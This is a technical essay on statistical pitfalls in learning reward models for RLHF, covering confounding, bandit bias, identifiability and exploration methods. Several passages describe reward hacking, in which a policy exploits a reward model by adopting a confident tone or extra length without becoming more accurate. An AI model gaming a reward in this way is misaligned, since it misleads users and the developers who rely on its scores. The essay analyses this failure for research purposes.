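In much preference data, the person who judges the responses also wrote the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that this makes the user's background a confounder, a hidden factor that affects both which responses are compared and which one is preferred. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and prefer them because of their profession. Lay users ask other questions and want plainer answers. A reward model trained on both groups may learn to favor jargon whenever the question is about a niche medical topic, and then score answers badly when a worried patient asks the same thing. Comparing two answers to the same prompt does not solve this, because it cancels only what expertise adds equally to both scores, and expertise changes the value of jargon itself. Assigning prompts to raters at random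 would break the link between a rater's background and the prompts they judge.

In their case study, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The two groups of raters wrote very different prompts. Synthetic labels from earlier work let the researchers also score each response on the other objective. They built six training sets that differed in how often the type of prompt matched the rater's objective, then tested reward models on prompts that did and did not match.

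When prompt and objective always matched in training, three reward models all scored just below 55% on the mismatched cases, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy improved as the training data included more mismatches. A model with a separate output for each objective did better than one that took the objective as an extra input. Adding a penalty that discouraged the model from encoding the type of prompt helped most when mismatches were rare.

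The experiment is a better demonstration of missing data than of hidden noise. All three models received the rater's objective as input, so the confounder was not hidden. They failed because the training data contained few or no examples of some combinations. A second experiment in the same paper produced a similar failure without any differences between users. Its reward was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. As the correlation between the two qualities in the training data rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8% on responses with the opposite correlation, but only from 69.3% to 67.6% on responses like those in training. Neither experiment measures how much bias an unrecorded trait causes in real preference data, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that developers cannot observe users' objectives directly in practice.

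*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) extends the diagnosis to reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score without giving people what they want. It attributes the problem to spurious correlations between ratings and surface features such as length or a confident tone, and proposes instrumental variables to remove what it calls "surface-feature confounding". Its causal diagram does not support this remedy. Instrumental variables correct for hidden causes of the response, and the diagram shows none. In it, the response determines the surface features, and no arrow runs from the unobserved aspects of preference to the response. A reward model can still overrate long answers, for instance because the long answers in its training data were usually also the better ones.

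### Why unlucky options stay underrated

Even when the noise is fresh, adaptive sampling can bias estimates while the data are limited. Statisticians study this with the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, in which somebody repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and observes a noisy payoff from the chosen one. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that the average payoff from each arm underestimates its true mean if the rule for choosing arms meets two conditions:

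- **Exploit.** If the rule would choose an arm with a given average so far, it would also choose that arm with a higher average from the same number of trials, all else being equal.
- **Independence of irrelevant options.** If the rule does not choose an arm, that arm's results have no influence on which of the others it chooses.

Many common rules meet both conditions, including the greedy rule, which always picks the arm with the highest average so far. The bias is zero only if an arm's results do not affect how often the rule chooses it. An arm with lucky early results gets more trials, which bring its average back down, while an arm with unlucky early results gets fewer, so its average stays low.

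Two arms and three trials are enough to show this. Each arm gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability, so both have a true mean of 0. The agent tries each arm once, then retries the one with the higher reward, breaking ties at random.

| First two payoffs | Chance | Average of the arm tried twice | Payoff of the other arm | Higher of the two averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both +1 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
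| One +1, one −1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Both −1 | 1/4 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Overall | | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.375 |

The entries are expected values over the third payoff. Each arm is equally likely to be the one with two trials, so its average is biased by (0.25 − 0.5)/2 = −0.125. The arm that looks better at the end has an expected average of 0.375, although both arms have a true mean of 0. An analyst who always reports on the first arm will therefore underrate it, while one who reports on the apparent winner will overrate it.

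Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula for the first of these errors:

bias of an arm's average = − Cov(average, number of trials) / expected number of trials

In the example, the covariance is 0.1875 and the expected number of trials is 1.5, so the bias is −0.125. They called Nie and colleagues' result "unfortunately misleading for practitioners" because it applies only when the arm and the stopping time are fixed in advance. Favouring successful arms during sampling pushes averages down, but stopping on a success or choosing the apparent winner pushes them up. For example, if you toss a fair coin until the first head, the expected proportion of heads is 0.69. A developer who stops collecting labels as soon as a new style of answer looks good will tend to overrate that style for the same reason.

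How long the downward bias lasts depends on exploration. In simulations by Nie and colleagues, an algorithm that gives less-tried arms a bonus soon removed almost all of the bias for the best arm. Under the greedy rule, that bias levelled off because the rule can permanently stop choosing the best arm after a bad start. Lai and Wei's condition also fails then, because information about that arm stops growing.

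In *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, Wang, Chen and Lu (2026) calculated the bias for a family of rules that includes UCB1, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus of √(2·log t / n) to the average of an arm tried n times in the first t trials. When one arm is clearly best, the bias in its average is negligible. The bias for an inferior arm is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the number of trials, which is much smaller than the random error. When arms tie for best, however, the bias measured in standard errors shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(log T), where T is the total number of trials.

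Wang and colleagues warn that this can distort statistical tests, but the bias is small in absolute terms. For two styles of answer that each earn a thumbs-up half the time, the main term of their formula gives a bias of about 13% of a standard error after 1,000 trials, and 10% after a million. At 1,000 trials, a true approval rate of 50% would look like 49.7% on average. More exploration reduces the bias but increases regret, which is the reward lost by trying inferior arms. Within this family of rules, halving the bias for a tied arm requires about four times as much regret.

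These theorems describe separate averages for a fixed set of arms. A reward model shares its parameters across responses, so one unluckily low label also lowers the scores of similar responses. Later labels on those responses can correct the mistake. The theorems explain how a policy can come to neglect a good kind of answer, but they don't give the size of the error in a neural network.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

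A policy trained on a reward model favours high-scoring responses, so the upward bias from choosing an apparent winner affects it more than the downward bias in a typical average. The simplest case is best-of-N sampling, in which a system generates N responses and returns the highest-scoring one. Suppose the responses are equally good and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The winning score is then too high by about 1.03 points on average with 4 responses, 1.77 with 16 and 2.51 with 100. Shin and colleagues note that the excess in this case grows roughly like √(2·log N).

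Each individual score in this example is unbiased. The error comes from the selection, so it also affects a reward model that developers fitted once to data from another source. More labels reduce this error by making the scores more precise, but the false reward for length in the generosity example would remain.

Liu, Lu and Sun's confidence intervals are one way to limit the damage. Their pessimistic version of best-of-N picks the response with the highest lower bound instead of the highest score. Between a response scoring 2.0 ± 1.5 and another scoring 1.6 ± 0.3, it would pick the second, because its lower bound is 1.3 and the first's is 0.5. They prove that the expected loss compared with a perfect choice shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of labelled comparisons. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the model of the raters is correct.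 If an interval doesn't account for a lasting trait of the users, it will be centred on the wrong value.

### How closely the control analogy fits

An appendix to *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Ram and colleagues, 2026) compares the training of language models with closed-loop identification in some detail. In the paper, several models train at once and learn from each other. They can share complete responses, only the rewards those responses earned, or a correct response to a problem that another model failed to solve.

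The appendix compares each form of sharing to an idea from system identification. Training on another model's responses as if the learner had written them is like using an open-loop estimator on closed-loop data. Sharing only rewards reduces noise but adds no new responses, just as better averaging cannot make up for an input that never varies. A correct response from another model resembles an outside reference signal because it does not come from the learner's behaviour.

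Liu, Ram and colleagues call this a "structural analogy about data under feedback", not a literal model of the learning problem. Their main reservation is that in identification, the engineer estimates a fixed plant, while their training builds a policy and has no such plant. This reservation applies less to reward models, which are meant to estimate raters' judgements. Those judgements exist outside the policy, at least as long as the policy does not change what raters think.

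Their comparison is weakest on endogeneity. Their rewards come from an automatic check that marks each answer right or wrong, so no rater's lasting quirks could influence both the response and the label. The error they describe arises when a learner treats another model's responses as its own and so misjudges how likely it was to produce them. They construct a case with three possible responses in which this error pushes the learner away from the correct update. Importance weighting, which weights each response by the ratio of the two models' probabilities of producing it, removes the error in principle, but the estimates can become very noisy.

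In the generosity example, weights based only on how common each length is would leave the slope at 0.5, because the ratings at each length would still reflect the generosity of the users who received answers of that length. To correct the slope, the weights would have to use the policy's probabilities given each user's history, which is the information the reward model lacked.

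## What can a reward model not learn from a policy that barely varies?

When a policy barely varies, the data fit many values equally well, whereas in the generosity example they strongly favored a wrong one. The fitted reward model ends up with one of these values for reasons unrelated to the raters. This can happen even when every label is correct, and more labels of the same kind would not help. The control literature has an example small enough to check by hand.

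### Two rooms that look the same under one thermostat

Example 2.2 in the 1976 paper by Gustavsson and colleagues is a plant with a one-step delay and a very simple controller:

y(t) + a·y(t−1) = b·u(t−1) + e(t)

u(t) = g·y(t)

In the heated room, y is the temperature's distance from its target, and u is the heater's power relative to its usual level. If the power stayed at that level, a fraction −a of any deviation would remain one step later. The heater's effect is b, the thermostat's setting is g, and e is fresh noise. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

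y(t) = (b·g − a)·y(t−1) + e(t)

The records therefore reveal only the combined number b·g − a, which is the fraction of a deviation that remains after one step. Here it is for two different rooms:

| Thermostat setting g | Room A (a = −0.9, b = 1) | Room B (a = −1.4, b = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| −0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 0 (switched off) | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The two rooms behave identically at g = −0.5. But with the thermostat off, Room A slowly returns to its target, while any deviation in Room B grows by 40% at every step. An engineer who mistook Room B for Room A would discover the error only after turning the thermostat down.

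These two rooms belong to an infinite family, because adding any number c to b and c·g to a leaves b·g − a unchanged. Knowing a helps, because b is then the only unknown, but Gustavsson and colleagues point out that knowing g does not. They also show that the engineer generally can't detect the problem from the records afterwards, because the competing models reproduce the same relation between input and output.

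A second thermostat setting lets the engineer solve for both a and b. If the engineer observes 0.4 at g = −0.5 and 0.7 at g = −0.2, the two equations −0.5·b − a = 0.4 and −0.2·b − a = 0.7 have only one solution, b = 1 and a = −0.9.

### How much variation is enough?

Engineers define sufficient variation through persistent excitation. For a signal v, let x(t) be the column vector of its last m values, v(t), v(t−1), …, v(t−m+1). The signal is persistently exciting of order m if the time average of the m × m matrix x(t)x(t)ᵀ converges to a positive definite matrix, so no weighted combination of the m values, with weights not all zero, is always zero.

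A dial that never moves from 3 is persistently exciting of order 1 but not of order 2, because today's setting minus yesterday's is always zero. A single sine wave has order 2, and noise drawn independently at every step has every order. Persistent excitation is stricter than Lai and Wei's condition because it requires the information in the weakest direction to grow in proportion to the number of observations, while theirs requires only that it grow a little faster than a logarithm.

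Theorem 1 in Gustavsson and colleagues' paper uses this definition to state when closed-loop records identify a plant. The engineer applies the prediction-error method directly, the loop contains a delay, and any outside signal is persistently exciting of every finite order. The controller may switch between several settings, provided that each operates for a lasting share of the time. The exact condition is that a matrix built from the feedback rules and the paths of the outside signals has full rank. In practice there are two main ways to meet it:

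- **Add outside signals.** If there are as many independent signals as plant inputs, and together they can move every input, the plant is identifiable whatever the feedback.
- **Switch controllers.** Without an outside signal, the engineer needs at least 1 + (number of inputs)/(number of outputs) suitably different controllers. A plant with one input and one output needs two.

Switching between two controllers can be more practical than adding an outside signal. The signal disturbs the output, so the engineer may need an excellent controller to keep the output within limits, and it can be easier to find two acceptable controllers than one excellent one.

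For some plants, a single controller with a longer memory is enough. If the thermostat in Room A reacted to the previous temperature, with u(t) = −0.5·y(t−1), the records would follow y(t) = 0.9·y(t−1) − 0.5·y(t−2) + e(t), and a and b could be worked out separately from the two coefficients.

### When a confident tone always accompanies accuracy

A reward model has the same difficulty when two features of a response always occur together. Suppose raters value accuracy at one point and do not care about tone, but the policy's accurate answers are always confident and its inaccurate ones always hesitant. An accurate answer then beats an inaccurate one in 73% of comparisons. A reward model predicts this rate exactly if its weights on accuracy and confident tone add up to 1, so weights of 1 and 0 fit the data as well as weights of 0 and 1.

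The fitting procedure must choose one pair of weights for confident tone and accuracy. Developers often add a small penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which makes it choose 0.5 for each. Rewriting a wrong answer in a confident tone then raises its score by half a point without helping the user. Changing tone is usually easier than becoming accurate, so further training may make responses more confident but no more accurate. Testing the reward model on fresh responses from the old policy would not reveal the problem, because tone and accuracy still occur together in those responses.

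A few exceptions in the data help less than one might expect. Suppose that the accurate answer is the confident one in 990 of 1,000 comparisons and the hesitant one in the other 10. The sum of the weights on accuracy and tone then has a standard error of about 0.07, but the weight on tone alone has a standard error of about 0.36. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment with truthfulness and instruction-following showed a milder form of the same problem.

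In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) use "feasible set" to mean the set of rewards that fit the feedback equally well. They say most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of this set and treat it as the true reward. They propose choosing the action or estimate with the smallest worst-case loss over the whole set.

Their approach also measures how much the ambiguity matters for a given use. Suppose both weights lie between 0 and 1. If developers only want to compare confident accurate answers with hesitant inaccurate ones, every feasible reward gives a gap of 1, so the ambiguity is harmless. If they want to know how much a confident tone adds to the reward for a wrong answer, the true value could be anything from 0 to 1. The safest estimate is 0.5, which could be off by as much as 0.5. No calculation on the same labels can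 reduce that maximum error, so developers need to collect labels on different responses.

They could have the same answer written in both tones, which adds an outside signal in the terms of Theorem 1, or collect responses from several policies, which switches controllers. Collecting from several policies works only if those policies combine tone and accuracy differently. Similarly, the engineer would have learned nothing from a second thermostat with the same g.

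Reward models are simpler than plants in that a rater's judgement of one pair does not depend on the previous pair. Variation over time is therefore unimportant, and only the differences between paired responses matter. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) state a condition on these differences in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Let ψ be the list of feature differences between the two responses in a comparison. The data are γ-diverse if the expected value of ψψᵀ is at least γ in every direction, whatever has happened before. In the tone example, γ is zero because the difference in tone minus the difference in accuracy never varies.

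Robots that learn from feedback have a similar problem. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) consider a robot that must learn which side effects people mind, such as breaking a vase. They note that asking for feedback only along the shortest path to the goal may give an inaccurate model of these side effects. Their method groups similar situations into clusters and asks about at least one from each.

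### Why good control leaves little to learn from

A successful policy tends to remove the variation that a reward model needs to learn from. Each action a controller takes both steers the system and provides information about it, and the best action for one purpose is rarely the best for the other. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described this conflict in the early 1960s and called the problem "dual control". In principle one can calculate the ideal compromise, but the calculation is far too large for all but the simplest problems.

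Most practical controllers estimate the system and then act as if the estimate were correct. *Iterated Least Squares in Multiperiod Control* (Lai and Robbins, 1982) proved that such a rule can settle on a wrong action with positive probability. Economists who study pricing call this incomplete learning.

Suppose a shop sells 10 − p items a day at price p, apart from noise. The best price is 5, which brings in 25 a day. The owner believes that daily sales are 16 − 4p and charges the best price under that belief, which is 2. The owner expects to sell 8 items a day at that price, and the shop does sell 8. Because sales match the prediction, the owner has no reason to revise the belief and keeps earning 16 a day instead of 25.

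Trying other prices would correct the belief at a modest cost. If a shop owner who already charges 5 alternates between 5 + δ and 5 − δ, average income falls by δ². A variation of 1 costs 4% of income, and a variation of 0.1 costs 0.04%. The information about the slope also grows with δ², so smaller variations require more data to estimate it. *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing* (den Boer and Zwart, 2014) keeps prices varied by forbidding any price too close to the average of earlier ones. The forbidden interval shrinks as the data accumulate.

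Adaptive controllers, which keep re-estimating the system they control while they run, can fail more dramatically. *Adaptive Systems, Lack of Persistency of Excitation and Bursting Phenomena* (Anderson, 1985) describes a repeating cycle. While the output is steady, the records contain little information and the estimates drift. Eventually the controller acts on a bad estimate and the output swings wildly. These swings provide the information needed to correct the estimates, so the output settles and the drift begins again.

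This can happen in Room A. Suppose the controller always chooses g so that, by its own estimates, 40% of a deviation remains, which requires g = (0.4 + a)/b. The estimates of (a, b) drift from (−0.9, 1) to (−0.45, 0.1), which fits the records just as well and still gives g = −0.5. A further error of −0.15 in a then changes g to −2, because the formula divides by 0.1. In the real room, the remaining fraction becomes −2 + 0.9 = −1.1, so each deviation is followed by a larger one with the opposite sign.

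Online RLHF sometimes collapses in a way that looks similar. In the Google DeepMind paper *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report that earlier online algorithms "tank" after a certain number of batches. They addressed this by adding a small positive number to the signal that reinforces each response. This changes the policy update but not the choice of comparisons, so lack of excitation is not an obvious explanation for the collapse. Their results also don't show the recovery that follows a burst.

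### How much variety do policies lose?

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) found that RLHF made a model's responses to the same prompt substantially less varied than training on example answers did. Later work on reinforcement learning mostly tracks entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads probability over the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). A policy that always picks the same token has an entropy of zero.

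*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring. If the entropy is in natural logarithms, this is like a choice between two tokens in which the probability of the less likely one drops from about 5% to about 1%. *What Broke & Why* attributes the fall to a feedback loop in which training reinforces the responses that win, so the policy concentrates on them and tries fewer alternatives.

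Researchers disagree about why entropy falls in that loop. *UloRL* (2025) attributes the fall to continued training on tokens that the model already predicts with high probability. Entropy gradually fell in all three models that the researchers trained normally, and rose when they excluded those tokens. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies three influences: the limit on how far one update may change a token's probability, the use of responses from older policies, and the diversity of the training data. It also links lower entropy to less diverse responses and to worse calibration, meaning that a model's confidence matches its accuracy less well. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) instead attributes the fall to random errors that accumulate over long training.

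Much of this work studies training with automatically checked answers, which needs no learned reward model. It shows that policies lose variety but does not measure what a reward model trained on their responses would fail to learn.

Entropy is also an imperfect measure of excitation. Asghari and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks whether a remark about drinking water is positive or negative. One pair of sampled responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The wording varies, so the entropy is above zero, but a reward model would learn almost nothing from a rater's choice between them. A choice between another pair, "positive" and "Neutral.", would show which answer the rater thinks is right. In the tone example, a policy could vary its wording, length and tone a great deal and still never vary tone independently of accuracy.

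Zhang and colleagues come closer to measuring excitation. They represented each response by 512 numbers taken from inside a language model and examined how the differences between paired responses were spread. Ten directions held 69% of the variation after online training with a standard method, and 59% with their own exploration method. The percentages they report for "effective dimension", which rose from 73% to 81% of the maximum, can't be right. If ten directions hold 69% of the variation, the effective dimension by their formula is at most about 21, or 4% of 512.

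### Raising the temperature and mixing policies

The simplest remedy is to sample more randomly. Language models have a temperature setting T that raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 2, a choice of 90% against 10% becomes 75% against 25%. Asghari and colleagues use a related method, in which the policy samples from its five most likely next tokens while they collect labels. When they test the policy, it always takes the most likely token, so it can vary its answers for raters without varying them for users.

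Developers can also preserve entropy during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) compares several methods and finds that all help to some degree. A KL penalty also made training more stable. A bonus that switches on when entropy falls below a target was more flexible but needed careful tuning. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), an entropy term with a fixed weight is not enough to prevent collapse.

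Mixing responses from different versions of the policy corresponds to switching controllers, and Anthropic and Meta did something similar when they refreshed their preference data with newer models. It is common to compare a response from the current policy with one from the starting policy. This adds variety, but it can make the comparisons too easy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information in a comparison is proportional to p·(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first response wins. That product is 0.25 when the responses are equally good and 0.018 when one scores four points higher, so for the same difference in features, the second comparison provides only 7% as much information.

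Zhang and colleagues tested this trade-off over three rounds of training. When both responses came from the current policy, the final model beat the base model 92.5% of the time and had an average reward of 0.21. When one response came from the previous policy and one from the starting policy, the figures were 91.7% and −2.63. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) warns that when the KL penalty is weak, taking both responses from the current policy can stop an algorithm from exploring properly, even if the starting policy covers the good responses well. Zhang and colleagues' single experiment does not contradict this warning, which describes a possible failure.

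### Rewarding unfamiliar responses

Random sampling is a poor way to find a very unlikely response. Xie and colleagues prove this for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats β·log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) as the reward of a response, where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the starting policy and β is the weight of the KL penalty. Online DPO samples both responses for each new comparison from the current policy.

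One worst-case example has only two possible responses, and the starting policy almost never gives the better one. For any β below about 0.087, there is a starting policy for which online DPO has a constant probability of staying at least 1/8 of a point below the optimum for the first ½·exp(1/(8β)) comparisons. That is 32 comparisons for β = 0.03, about 134,000 for β = 0.01 and 36 billion for β = 0.005. The example shows that online labels don't help with responses the policy never generates.

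Their algorithm, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss. In each round, the current policy writes one response and the starting policy writes the other, ỹ. A rater compares them, and the new policy minimises

α·Σ log π(ỹ|x) − Σ log σ( β·log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β·log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] )

The second sum is the ordinary DPO loss, which is the reward model's loss with DPO's own reward in place of the model's score. The first sum lowers the probability of responses that the starting policy already produces. That probability shifts to less familiar responses, so the policy tries them unless the labels rank them lower. This follows the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means acting as if untested options were good, since the labels will soon correct that assumption if it is wrong.

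Xie and colleagues prove that after T comparisons, the best policy found so far falls short of the optimum by at most the order of

(V + R)·e^(2R)·√( C·log(|Π|·T/δ)·log²T / T )

Here R is the largest possible reward, V limits how far policies may depart from the starting one, |Π| is the number of policies under consideration, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. C measures how hard it is to cover all those policies with one fixed distribution of responses. In the two-response example, choosing each response half the time keeps C at 2 or less, no matter how rarely the starting policy gives the better one. This removes the exponential dependence on 1/β. The bound still grows exponentially with R, and it assumes the algorithm finds the exact minimum of a loss with many local minima.

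In a test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, XPO won 29.4% of comparisons on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 after three rounds, while the same procedure without the extra term won 27.3%. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, the scores were 27.2 and 24.9. Xie and colleagues caution that repeating a run with a different random seed can change the results by three or four points, so these gains may be due to chance.

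SELM and VPO, two methods from the same period, also add exploration bonuses to DPO. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) identifies a flaw in the theory behind them. In that theory, the bonus for a reward model is the highest KL-penalised reward that any policy could achieve under it. The KL penalty keeps the policy that achieves this near the starting one, so the bonus does not favour unfamiliar responses. Li and colleagues prove that, with the usual KL penalty, adding the bonus does not change the resulting set of policies. SELM and VPO explore in practice because their implementations depart from the theory.

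The paper proposes GEB, a family of bonuses that provably favours rare responses, and compares it with the earlier methods. The table shows how often each trained model beat its base model on held-out prompts.

| Method | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO, no bonus | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| GEB, simplest version | 81.0% | 74.3% |

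Each of the three earlier bonuses did better than plain DPO with one model and worse with the other. GEB outperformed it with both models, but by margins no larger than the variation between seeds that Xie and colleagues observed. GEB also barely changed measured diversity. The share of distinct four-word sequences was 84.2% for both plain DPO and the simplest version of GEB, and 84.5% for the other two versions.

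Bonuses helped more when good answers were rare. Li and colleagues collected 12,000 mathematics problems that a model had failed to solve in two attempts and trained it on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. Averaged over three tests, the model trained with plain DPO solved 56.9% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, while the GEB versions solved between 61.9% and 62.8%. Xie and colleagues' theory predicts that random sampling will fail when good answers are rare.

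### Rewarding comparisons that fill a gap

A bonus for rare responses takes no account of which comparisons raters have already made. Zhang and colleagues' method, DEPO, does. It keeps a running total of past feature differences,

V = λI + Σ ψψᵀ

where λ is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. The uncertainty about a new comparison is then

radius = c·√(ψᵀ·V⁻¹·ψ)

Suppose there are two features, length and humour, and λ = 1. After 100 comparisons that differed by one unit of length and not at all in humour, the radius is about 0.1·c for another such comparison and c for one that differs only by one unit of humour. The bonus is designed to steer the policy towards humour, because the labels so far provide no information about it.

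Zhang and colleagues bound the method's total regret, which measures how much less often its responses win than the best policy's. Over T rounds, the bound grows roughly like d·√T, where d is the number of features, so the bound on average regret per round shrinks like 1/√T. The proof requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of known features.

They also derive a bound for γ-diverse data, which replaces d·√T with √(d·T/γ) plus a term that does not grow with T. They present this as an improvement, but under their assumptions it can improve the bound only by logarithmic factors. They assume that ψ has length at most 1, so the variation across all d directions adds up to at most 1, and γ is at most 1/d. Even at that largest value of γ, √(d·T/γ) equals d·√T. The theorem therefore does not show that more diverse data helps, although it may well help in practice.

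Unlike the algorithm in the theorem, the practical one adds the radius to the DPO reward of a response ỹ already in the dataset, and puts the sum s through the logistic function. The push on ỹ's probability is proportional to σ(s)·(1 − σ(s)), which is largest when s is zero. If training has reduced the DPO reward of ỹ to −2, a radius of 2 more than doubles the push towards restoring it. If the DPO reward is still 0, the same radius cuts the push by more than half. The bonus therefore works mainly by restoring the probability of responses that training has started to make less likely, and does less to find new ones. This may be useful when a few labels have gone against a good response by chance.

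DEPO's results were better than its theory suggests. After three rounds with a Llama 3 model, it won 41.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 36.1% for DPO and 38.2% for XPO, with reported error margins of about 0.6 points. On programming problems with a different model, it solved 62.5% of the easy ones and 18.8% of the medium ones, compared with 57.6% and 14.5% for DPO. It beat DPO by only one point on the hard ones.

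### Choosing which responses to compare

Developers can also leave the policy as it is and choose more carefully which of its responses to send to raters. In Thompson sampling, they keep many plausible reward models, draw one at random and pick the response it scores highest. They then draw again to pick the other response. The models agree where they have plenty of data, so the random draws matter mostly where the labels leave the reward uncertain. Dwaracherla and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* to train better reward models, but they kept the policy fixed.

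Asghari and colleagues update the policy as well. For each prompt, the policy writes sixteen responses, and a hundred small networks attached to a shared language model each predict which response would win in every possible pair. Raters then compare the pair for which these predictions vary most. Each network includes a random part that training never changes, which helps keep the predictions different where the labels don't constrain them.

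In the tone example, suppose half of the networks score answers on accuracy and the other half on tone. All of them predict a 73% chance that a rater will prefer a confident accurate answer to a hesitant inaccurate one, so that comparison wouldn't show which half is right. If the choice is between a hesitant accurate answer and a confident inaccurate one, the accuracy half predicts a 73% chance that the rater will prefer the accurate answer, and the tone half predicts 27%. The algorithm would choose this pair, and the raters' choices would soon show which half is right. But it can only choose the pair if both answers are among the sixteen responses. If the policy writes a hesitant accurate answer once in a thousand attempts, only 1.6% of prompts will have one among their responses.

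With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance of ordinary offline RLHF with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate that the advantage would reach a factor of 1,000 at a million labels. They offer no formal guarantee.

The tenfold saving comes from other changes as well as exploration. The offline version collected all its labels from the starting policy, while the new method updated the policy after every 64 comparisons and included the positive adjustment that prevents collapse. The labels came from a larger reward model that simulated human raters, with choices that followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The same simulator evaluated the final policies. The simulation leaves out differences among real raters.

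### What exploration costs

Too much exploration can do as much damage as too little. When Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of DEPO's bonus, the average reward on general prompts after three rounds was 0.66 at the best weight, −1.06 at a tenth of that weight and −1.33 at twice that weight. Li and colleagues also found that a bonus too large relative to the main loss made the policy worse, while one too small had no effect.

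On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, DEPO's score fell from 32.8% to 32.2% in the second round before rising to 32.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that exploration had pushed the policy into uncertain territory. Exploration is unlikely to be the main cause, though, because plain DPO fell further, from 32.8% to 30.8%.

There are reasons to expect exploration to reduce safety, but the size of the effect is harder to estimate because the main evaluations of XPO, GEB, DEPO and Asghari and colleagues' method concentrate on preference, knowledge, reasoning and coding. Exploration is most useful when β is small, but a small β also lets the policy move furthest from behaviour that developers have tested. Xie and colleagues call the choice of β important for safety and reliability. A method that favours responses with uncertain rewards will sometimes generate harmful ones. Showing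 exploratory responses only to paid raters would protect users while labels are being collected.

Bonuses carry a further risk because they change the policy. If training stops before the labels correct an overly optimistic reward estimate, the finished model may keep producing the response the bonus encouraged. Actively choosing which responses to compare doesn't create this incentive, because it only selects among responses the policy would have written anyway. For the same reason, it can't separate the effect of tone on reward from that of accuracy if the two always vary together in the policy's responses.

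## Must a reward model be right everywhere, or only where the policy goes?

When responses vary, developers can use the labels to distinguish between reward models, such as one that rewards accuracy and one that rewards a confident tone. But they can identify the correct model only if it belongs to the family they are fitting. If no model in the family matches the raters' judgement everywhere, the best fit is a compromise that is usually most accurate where the data are densest, and the policy moves away from that region during training.

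### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose responses differ only in their amount of detail, x, and raters value them at 4x − x². Detail helps up to x = 2, where the reward is 4, and hurts beyond that. Developers fit a straight line, a + b·x, to a large number of ratings. The rated responses are normally distributed around μ with variance s². Least squares gives

b = Cov(4x − x², x) / Var(x) = 4 − 2μ

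a = μ² − s²

because the covariance of x² and x is 2μ·s². The fitted slope equals the slope of the true curve at μ. The line therefore shows correctly whether a little more detail would improve the current policy's responses, but it is wrong about responses far from μ.

If all the ratings come from a starting policy at μ = 0, the fitted line has slope 4, and a policy trained on this line without refitting it keeps adding detail indefinitely. At x = 6 the line gives a score of 24 − s², while the true reward is −12. More ratings from the starting policy would not help, because the line already fits them as well as any line can.

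If developers instead refit the line to the current policy's responses, the slope falls to 2 when μ reaches 1 and to 0 when μ reaches 2. Training then stops at the best response, provided that the policy moves in small enough steps between refits. The final reward model gives every response the same score. It describes the raters' preferences poorly, since the true reward is 0 at x = 0 and 4 at x = 2, but it correctly shows that no small change would improve the policy. Training on comparisons instead of ratings leads to the same stopping point. The intercept cancels when two responses are compared, and the slope fitted under the Bradley-Terry model differs in size but still reaches zero at μ = 2.

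Fresh data alone do not guarantee this result. If the developers omit the intercept, forcing the line through the origin, the slope at μ = 2 is still 1.2 when s² = 1. Refitting then stops only at about x = 3.5, where the true reward is about 1.8. The fitting procedure optimizes the accuracy of the scores, but the differences between scores determine how the policy changes, and a model with roughly accurate scores can still get those differences wrong.

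Old data can also spoil the result. If half of the ratings come from the starting policy at 0 and half from the current policy at μ, the fitted slope is 4 − μ, so training stops at x = 4. The true reward there is 0, the same as at the start.

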